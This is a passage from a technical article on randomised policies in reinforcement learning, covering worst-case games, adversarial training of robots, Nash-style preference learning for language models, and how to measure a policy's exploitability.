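because an attempt that succeeds with probability q takes 1/q tries on average. This is smallest when 0.8/q² = 0.2/(1 − q)², which means that q is twice 1 − q. The agent should therefore look left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3, and it needs 1.8 looks on average. An agent with memory can look left and then right, which takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 looks.

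| Policy | Looks if the cookie is on the left | Looks if it is on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | Never finds it | No finite average |
| Left with probability 0.8 each time | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Left with probability 2/3 each time | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Fair coin each time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left, then right | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Right, then left | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Fair coin for the first jar, then the other | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

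Looking left 80% of the time, to match the beliefs, is no better than flipping a fair coin. An agent that remembers where it has looked does as well as the best agent without memory, even if it starts with the less likely jar.

More generally, when one of several guesses is right and the agent has no memory, it should choose each guess with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that guess. Eysenbach and Levine derive the same rule and show that MaxEnt RL follows it if the reward for each guess is half the logarithm of the belief. With an entropy weight of 1, the rewards in the example are −0.11 for the left jar and −0.80 for the right. The designer must already know the beliefs to set these rewards.

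The probability of 2/3 does not come from the indifference principle, because that policy takes twice as long if the cookie is on the right, whereas an equalising policy would take equally long on either side. If somebody who knew the policy hid the cookie to make the search as long as possible, an agent without memory should flip a fair coin for every look. An agent with memory can still benefit from randomness, but it should flip the coin only for the first look. Its search then takes 1.5 looks on average wherever the cookie is.

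Ghosh and colleagues tested repeated guessing on pictures of clothing. The agent had to say which of ten types a picture showed. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess and kept trying until it was right or had made 20 guesses. They trained a Q-learning agent with a neural network on 10,000 pictures. For each new picture, the agent gave the same answer every time, so if its first answer was wrong, it lost 20 points.

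They compared this agent with one that guessed at random after a wrong first answer, and with another that tried the remaining types in order of probability. When the first answer is wrong, random guessing gives 8.8 wrong answers on average, including the first. Trying the types in order gives at most 9, and fewer if the right answer comes early. All three agents did equally well on the training pictures, but the one that repeated its answer did worst on new ones. It did worst because it ignored the fact that its first answer was wrong, which a deterministic rule could have taken into account.

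### Putting randomness in the right places

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus meant to stop an agent from repeating a wrong guess can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy if it ignores the agent's uncertainty. For example, an agent may need to act deterministically in mazes like those it has practised and explore at random only in unfamiliar ones. A bonus with the same weight everywhere rewards randomness equally in both.

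A random policy can also look good just because it takes a harmful action less often. In one of the paper's proofs, the agent can "stay", which always earns 0, or "switch", which earns 1 in one possible MDP and loses a large amount c in another. Suppose the second MDP has a probability of 0.01 and c is 199. Always switching is the best policy with 99% probability, but it loses 1 per step on average. Choosing each action with equal probability loses only 0.5, while the deterministic policy of always staying loses nothing.

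Another example has two equally likely MDPs and two ways to switch. Each way gives a reward of 1 in one MDP and −2 in the other, so the best policy without memory is to always stay, although this is not optimal in either MDP. An agent that can see and remember its rewards can do better by trying one way of switching, with an expected reward of −0.5, and then using the right one for the rest of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives an expected return of 8.5. The best policy does not need to randomise in either example.

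Ghosh and colleagues also propose a training method, LEEP, that makes a policy more random where it is less certain. LEEP trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. To form the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the policies gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The combined policy is therefore close to deterministic where the individual policies confidently agree and more random where they don't.

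Agents trained on 200 levels of each of four video games that generate new levels automatically, then played the full range of levels. LEEP, using four policies, did better than PPO, a standard training algorithm, in three of the games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO got worse at new levels during training until it performed below the random policy it had started with, a decline that LEEP avoided.

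The PPO agents already had an entropy bonus, so the improvement did not come simply from adding one. Running several policies without the penalty for disagreement helped less than LEEP, as did combining the policies by a plain average. However, LEEP estimates the agent's uncertainty only roughly because it uses just a few samples of the training levels. These comparisons also do not show how a deterministic agent with memory would have performed.

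### Is determinism the cause?

Standard RL and MaxEnt RL differ both in how the agent trains and in whether it acts randomly in use. In the navigation task, adding noise to the standard policy changed only its behaviour in use, which helped with the obstacle but created other problems. The opposite test would train a policy with random actions, then remove the randomness in use. If the policy still succeeded, one could attribute its robustness to training.

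Training with random actions can make a deterministic policy safer. Suppose a robot earns 10 for taking a path along a ledge and 8 for taking a path further away, and one stray movement on the ledge makes it fall and earn nothing. If it acts randomly enough to make a stray movement on 30% of its trips, the ledge path earns only 7 on average, so the robot learns to take the other path. The designer can then remove the randomness, and the robot will still be safe from a gust of wind that would have pushed it off the ledge.

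This requires an algorithm that accounts for the random movements when it calculates a path's value. Many algorithms add noise only to explore and look for the policy that would be best without it. Such an algorithm would still choose the ledge, even after the robot had fallen from it many times in training. Eysenbach and Levine raised the exploration noise fivefold in the robust methods of Tessler and colleagues and found no significant improvement, so more varied data alone may not be enough.

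Eysenbach and Levine note that many papers on MaxEnt RL train a stochastic policy but evaluate the corresponding deterministic one. For robots, this usually means taking the policy's mean action, such as the average steering angle. This makes sense when the likely actions are all close to the mean, but not when the policy chooses between very different options. In the earlier example of a robot facing a pillar, the best policy against the adversary steers hard left or hard right with equal probability. The mean action is to drive straight at the pillar, which earns no reward even without an adversary.

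Taking the most likely action instead would avoid the pillar, but it would make the policy predictable again. In the route game, the maximin policy's most likely action is always route B, so an adversary that knows the policy could reduce the robot's reward from 4.29 to 2. Removing the randomness after training therefore removes any protection that depended on hiding the sampled action, but may keep the benefit of practice.

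Deterministic policies can also learn to be robust directly. Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, to train the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. Eysenbach and Levine compared the resulting methods with MaxEnt RL on simulated robots whose mass changed after training. MaxEnt RL with a large entropy bonus did at least about as well overall. But when the competing methods had larger neural networks, the method whose adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action did best on a much heavier hopping robot. For that type of interference, some deterministic policy is always optimal, as the earlier analysis of action attacks showed.

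This kind of test suits deterministic policies because the robot's mass does not depend on what the robot is about to do. A heavier body may require different movements, but they do not need to be unpredictable. If the agent can sense the change, it can respond with a different fixed action. The maze agents trained to minimise regret had the same advantage because they could see where the cheese was.

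None of these substitutes would be enough in Littman's soccer game. An attacker could practise from every position, remember every earlier move and see the whole field, but if it used a fixed rule to choose its next move from this information, a defender who knew the rule could still block it.

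## Computing and testing a stochastic worst-case policy

In the route game, a single equation gives the robot's probabilities. But Littman's soccer game has 760 positions with five actions for each player, and the agent starts without knowing the rules. Such a game requires an algorithm to find the probabilities and a separate test to check them.

### A linear program in every state

For each state s, the agent needs the payoff matrix from Shapley's recursion, with an entry Q(s, a, o) for each pair of its own action a and the adversary's action o. It then solves the usual linear program for a matrix game, looking for probabilities π(a) and a number v that

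maximise v, subject to Σₐ π(a)Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every o,

The largest possible v is the value of the state, V(s).

Littman's minimax-Q algorithm learns the table by playing. Each step of training has three parts:

1. The agent draws an action from its current policy, or explores by picking one uniformly at random. It observes the adversary's action o, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its estimate of Q(s, a, o) part of the way towards r + γV(s′).
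3. It solves the linear program for s with the new estimate, then stores the resulting probabilities as its policy in s and the maximum as V(s).

In the repeated route game with a discount factor of 0.5, suppose the current estimates equal the payoffs of a single delivery, so that V is 4.29. The robot takes A, the adversary disturbs B, and the robot earns 10. The new target for this pair of actions is 10 + 0.5 × 4.29, or 12.14. Moving the estimate halfway to the target raises it from 10 to 11.07. The linear program then lowers the probability of A from 0.286 to 0.265 and raises V to 4.41. After many such updates with a slowly shrinking step size, the probability of A and V approach their correct values of 0.225 and 7.60.

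Unlike ordinary Q-learning, minimax-Q records the adversary's action, and it solves a linear program instead of taking a maximum over actions. Solving these programs takes a lot of computation. Littman's agents had to solve one at every training step, which he describes as somewhat problematic. In games with alternating turns, the agent can avoid the linear program by finding the minimum value over the adversary's actions for each of its own actions, then choosing the action with the largest minimum.

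### Why simple updates go round in circles

If a neural network represents the policy, training each player against the other's current policy instead of solving the linear program may never converge.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, so both should choose each side with probability 1/2. Suppose both start with heads and take turns playing a best response. The second player switches to tails, the first follows, the second switches back to heads, and the first follows again. After these four changes both show heads again, and neither player has randomized.

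Taking small steps instead doesn't solve the problem. Let u be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let v be the same for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is uv, and the solution is u = v = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

u′ = u + ηv and v′ = v − ηu, so u′² + v′² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²).

Every step therefore takes the players further from the solution. With η = 0.1, they circle it about once every 63 steps, and each circle ends 37% further out. With η = 0.01, each circle ends only 3% further out but takes 628 steps. If the players update in turn, they move along an ellipse around the solution without getting any closer.

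Gradient steps can also stop in the wrong place. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one player chooses θ to raise θ²ω² − θω and the other chooses ω to lower it. The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, but both gradients are also zero wherever θω = 1/2. At θ = 1 and ω = 1/2, the first player gets −1/4, the worst it can do against that ω. Raising or lowering θ would improve its result, but its gradient is zero, so gradient steps leave θ unchanged. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that players who start with θω above 1/2 and follow the gradient continuously end up on the curve θω = 1/2.

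### Averaging over time

In fictitious play, each player keeps a record of how often the other has chosen each option and plays a best response to those frequencies. In the single-delivery route game, the robot takes A if the adversary has disturbed A in at most 4/7 of the rounds so far. The adversary disturbs A if the robot has taken A in at least 2/7 of them. (Both choose A in a tie.)

Suppose the robot takes A and the adversary disturbs A in the first round. The robot then takes B in rounds 2 to 7, A in rounds 8 to 12, B in rounds 13 to 30 and A in rounds 31 to 40. The choices still cycle, in longer and longer runs, but the frequencies move towards the solution.

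| Rounds played | Robot's share of A | Adversary's share of A | Guarantee if the robot mixes in these proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 3.14 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 0.200 | 0.567 | 3.60 |
| 40 | 0.400 | 0.575 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 0.310 | 0.640 | 4.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.283 | 0.561 | 4.26 |

The final share of 0.283 is close to 2/7, or 0.286, but this is partly luck, since the share was 0.309 after 857 rounds and 0.270 after 982. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge in every finite zero-sum game, though possibly slowly. The robot's latest choice never becomes a good policy. In round 1,000, for example, it takes A, and always taking A guarantees nothing.

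Multiplicative weights, the online-learning rule that shrinks the weight of each action according to its loss, has a bound on how long this takes. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) links regret to exploitability. Suppose the robot earns an average of r̄ per round over T rounds, and the two players' regrets are R₁ and R₂. No fixed route would have earned more than r̄ + R₁/T against the adversary's average strategy, so the value of the game cannot exceed that. The robot's average policy would have earned at least r̄ − R₂/T against any fixed disturbance. It therefore guarantees at least the value of the game minus (R₁ + R₂)/T. With two options each and 10,000 rounds, multiplicative weights brings the robot's guarantee to within 0.12 of the game's value, 4.29.

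The rule needs a weight for every option, which is a problem if the options are whole policies, because a task with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies. Huang, Wu and colleagues faced this problem in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, where an adversary chooses among reward functions consistent with an expert's behaviour. They instead used follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the past rewards and finds the best policy for the total. Each round then requires solving only an ordinary MDP, and after T rounds the policy falls short of the best guarantee by at most a constant divided by √T.

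Averaging policies is harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't usually produce a network that behaves like a mixture of the two. The designer can instead save the old networks and have the agent pick one at random at the start of each episode, but this uses a lot of memory if the networks are large.

### Growing a population of policies

The double oracle algorithm keeps a small set of options for each player. It solves the game restricted to these sets, then searches all options for each player's best response to the other's strategy in that solution. It adds these responses to the sets and repeats until neither player has a better response outside its set.

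This can save a lot of work. In the game Plus One, each player writes a number. A number higher than the opponent's by exactly one wins 1, and a number higher by two or more loses 2. Suppose both players start with only the number 1. The best response to 1 is 2, so both add it. Both now play 2 in the restricted game, and the best response to 2 is 3, so both add that too. The restricted game with 1, 2 and 3 has the same solution as the full game, so the algorithm stops after using three numbers, even if the players may write any number up to a million.

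Policy space response oracles (PSRO) applies the idea to games with too many options to list. It uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response, and fills in the payoff matrix by simulating matches between all the saved policies. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), which calls this small matrix game a metagame, extends the method to minimax regret. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses the same loop to train a computer network's defender against an attacker.

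An algorithm can also update the mixture continually while the population grows. Online double oracle does this with multiplicative weights but resets every policy to the same weight whenever it adds one. Wang and colleagues avoid the reset by giving each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the beginning. This takes only one evaluation, because the policy's total past loss equals the number of rounds times its loss against the opponent's average strategy. If two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, their method plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, instead of 1/3 each. They report that a version which partly discounts past losses can substantially reduce exploitability in small poker games and other test games.

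Their theoretical guarantee covers only opponents who use the policies found so far. PSRO has a similar weakness in practice, because a best response that training fails to find cannot enter the population. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that a limited training budget fills populations with under-trained policies, and that larger populations bring diminishing returns.

### Regularised updates

A third remedy makes the latest policy itself converge, so that nobody has to save or average old ones. Each player adds a pull of strength α towards a reference policy. In matching pennies with a uniform reference, a simple version of the update is

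u′ = u + η(v − αu) and v′ = v − η(u + αv).

With η = 0.1, the distance to the solution grows by 0.5% per step without the pull and shrinks by 0.5% per step with α = 0.1.

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this with KL penalties. If q(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy and ρ is the reference policy, or "magnet", each step maximises

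Σₐ π′(a)q(a) − α KL(π′, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π′, π).

The first penalty keeps the new policy π′ near the magnet, and the second keeps it near the current policy π. Sokota and colleagues proved that in a matrix game, the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per step if the steps are small enough. The evidence for convergence is experimental when a neural network runs such updates in many states at once.

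The pull also moves the solution. With a uniform magnet and α = 1 for both players in the route game, the robot settles on taking A with probability 0.322 instead of 0.286. Lowering α to 0.1 gives 0.288 but requires the players to take smaller steps. The designer can therefore start with a strong pull and weaken it gradually.

Another solution is to update the magnet during training. DeepMind built DeepNash in 2022 to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The program trains until the policies in the penalised game settle, then makes them the new references and repeats the process. In the route game with α = 1, the first four rounds of this procedure give A probabilities of 0.322, 0.275, 0.280 and 0.286. At the solution, the policy and its reference are the same, so the pull vanishes. DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert human players on an online platform, but Stratego is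 far too large for anyone to calculate how exploitable the program is.

Optimistic updates can make the latest policy converge without any pull. Each player assumes that the latest change in the action values will continue and updates for it in advance. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges if the game has an equilibrium that uses every option. The route game has such an equilibrium, but Plus One does not if players may write 4 or more.

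### Training robots against an adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) introduced a method of the same name, RARL, which applies the two-player approach to simulated robots. A protagonist learns the task while an adversary learns to push the robot at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. They take turns training, each against a fixed copy of the other, which takes much less computation than solving a game in every state.

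*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) compares 50 policies per task, trained from different random starting points, with policies trained without an adversary. On four of the five robots, the RARL policies had higher average rewards even with no disturbance. They were also more robust to changes in the robot's mass and the ground's friction, and to pushes from a newly trained adversary, though that adversary applied the same kind of force as the one in training. RARL has no safeguard against cycling, and the paper says that very large forces make training unstable.

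Later methods replaced the single pair of players. Kamalaruban and colleagues treat the parameters of both networks as draws from mixed strategies. They use Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step and can move the players away from false solutions such as the curve θω = 1/2. On eight simulated robots with altered masses, they report consistently better results than earlier methods. But their training ends with one deterministic policy, so unpredictability cannot explain the improvement. Even without an adversary in training, noisy updates did about as well as the older robust methods, or better.

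The RAP method trains the agent against several adversaries at once, so that it doesn't prepare for only one. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, build a collection of environments instead. They solve one environment, search for the dynamics that are worst for the resulting policy, add these to the collection and repeat. The agent takes the action whose lowest value across the collection is highest. This suits (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty, where a deterministic policy is enough, but in the route game this rule would always pick B and guarantee only 2.

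Other methods train against false observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train the agent and an adversary in turn, as RARL does, but the adversary changes what the agent sees. On Ant, a four-legged robot, they tested the agents with hundreds of adversaries and recorded the lowest average reward:

| Training on Ant | Reward without an attack | Reward under the strongest attack |
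|---|---|---|
| Standard (PPO) | 5,687 | −872 |
| Penalty for acting differently after similar observations | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned adversary | 4,894 | 33 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Learned adversary, memory and a similar penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The adversary alone helped little on this robot. Most of the gain came from combining it with memory and the penalty that makes the network less sensitive to small errors in its inputs.

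Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, try to stop agents overfitting to the attacks they meet in training. One part of their adversary chooses how to disrupt a team of agents and gets an entropy bonus for varying its choices. Another part produces false observations that lead the agents towards the chosen disruption. They report that teams trained this way were robust to several kinds of attack in StarCraft II and simulated driving, and still performed well when not attacked.

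In these methods the adversary mainly gives the agent harder practice. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, also mix whole policies after training. Their agent has a small set of policies, each of which does better than any mixture of the others against some attack. The agent draws one policy per episode and uses Exp3 to shift probability towards those that get higher rewards. With five policies and 1,000 episodes, its average reward is guaranteed to fall short of that of the best policy in the set by at most 18% of the maximum possible return, whatever the attacks. With 10,000 episodes, the limit falls to about 6%.

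### Preference games for language models

Developers of language models often train a reward model that gives each answer a single score, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. People's preferences may not fit such a scale. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer then loses to another answer 60% of the time. A model that gives each answer with probability 1/3 wins an average of 50% of its comparisons with any fixed answer, because it wins 50%, 60% or 40% of the time depending on which answer it draws.

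The reward model cannot rank these answers consistently, because A would need to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Small errors in the data determine which answer scores highest, and the language model then learns to give that answer nearly every time.

When the preferences are uneven, the indifference principle gives unequal probabilities. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. C has the highest average win rate, so a reward model would rank it first, even though people prefer B to C. The equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and this mixture wins 50% of the time against every answer.

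Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training language models for this equilibrium. They learn a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one people would choose. The policy then plays a game in which its payoff is the probability of winning the comparison. In one of their examples, the preferences of three groups of people together form a cycle. A reward model favours only the first answer when the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and only the second when that group is slightly larger. The equilibrium probabilities change gradually, from 1/3 each to about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 if the first group's share falls by 0.03.

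The opponent in this game is a competing policy, not an attacker who has seen the model's answers. Mixing ensures that no other policy wins more than half of the comparisons on average, but an individual user may still get an answer they dislike. If information about the user's preferences can be obtained, adapting the answer to them may work better than choosing at random.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a regularised update. As *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) explains, it alternates between moving the current policy part of the way towards a reference policy and raising the probability of answers that tend to beat the resulting blend. Munos and colleagues prove that when the policy is a table, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game, so there is no need to store old models. They also propose Nash-EMA, which resembles fictitious play but approximates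 the past policies with a running average of their parameters. They tested their methods on summarising text, with another language model as the judge.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one policy can play both sides because the game is symmetric. The paper's method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several attempts at a task from the same policy and rewards each one with the proportion of the others that it beats. If the learning algorithm has low regret, the average of the policies produced during training is close to the equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't cover the latest policy, which may still cycle. The experiments used simulated control tasks instead of language. When the preferences formed a cycle, policies trained with a reward model always became deterministic, while self-play consistently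 found the equilibrium.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the single solution of the penalised game as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

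Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, find a weakness in methods that learn only from comparisons between their own answers. If the KL penalty is weak, the policy quickly stops sampling answers that seem poor, so it may never correct an early mistake. For example, with a penalty strength of 0.05, an answer whose estimated chance of winning is 0.5 lower becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the reference. Nan and colleagues prove that regret can grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. They remove this exponential growth by adding a second policy that deliberately explores.

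### Measuring exploitability

A policy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the reward the policy earns against a best-responding adversary. In the route game, flipping a fair coin has an exploitability of 4.29 − 3 = 1.29, and always taking A has one of 4.29.

The adversary from training is a poor test because the agent has already learned to deal with it. The tester should instead freeze the policy and train a new adversary until the agent's reward stops falling. With the policy frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it. Zhang and colleagues note that this training doesn't require access to the agent's network.

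*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this test in a two-player game and estimates exploitability by the new adversary's success rate. Agents whose two sides had trained with separate PPO learners lost 96% of the time on one side and 91% on the other. The results also showed that PSRO and a league of past opponents can make agents harder to exploit. In a symmetric game such as this one or Littman's soccer, an optimal policy should break even, so the tester already knows the value of the game.

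If the value is unknown, the tester can bound it from both sides. After 100 rounds of fictitious play, the robot's average policy guarantees 4.14, which is what it earns against the adversary's best response. The robot's best response to the adversary's average strategy is B, which earns 4.56. The value must lie between these two numbers, so neither player's average strategy can be more than 0.42 from guaranteeing it. In a large game, the bounds are only as accurate as the two best responses used to compute them.

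The indifference principle gives another test, because a difference between payoffs that should be equal can reveal an error. At the same point in fictitious play, the robot's policy earns 4.14 when the adversary disturbs A and 4.48 when it disturbs B. Against the adversary's average strategy, route A is worth 3.60 and route B 4.56. All four numbers should be 4.29. In tasks with many steps, the tester must compare total values, including future rewards, as the path consistency check does for KL-penalised policies.

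Random rewards make small gaps hard to detect. The tester would need about 8,000 deliveries against each of the two disturbances to measure the difference in average reward between them with a standard error of 0.05. An equalising policy is not necessarily optimal, so the tester must also check that no unused option does better.

### When a weak adversary makes a policy look safe

A trained adversary shows how badly the policy can do, but not that it cannot do worse. If the adversary has trained too little, the measured exploitability is too low. Zhang and colleagues show how large this error can be by attacking the same Ant agents in several ways, always with the same limit on how much each observation could change:

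| Attack on the observations | Standard agent | Agent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Attack based on the agent's value estimates | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Strongest earlier attack | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned adversary | −872 | 2,511 |

The standard agent almost stopped moving forward under the strongest earlier attack, and the learned adversary made it walk in the wrong direction. Someone who tested only with random noise would have concluded that this agent was robust and better than the agent with the penalty. The weaker attacks even raised the average reward of the agent with the penalty, so someone who tested only those attacks would not have expected a stronger one to lower it.

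For this reason, Zhang and colleagues reported the worst result over hundreds of adversaries trained with different methods and settings. They also trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness, so that one lucky run would not decide the comparison. A tester can make the estimate more reliable by training several adversaries from different starting points and checking whether longer training still lowers the agent's reward. Some of the adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained for sumo wrestling did no better than ordinary opponents. An adversary with that result has probably failed to find a best response.
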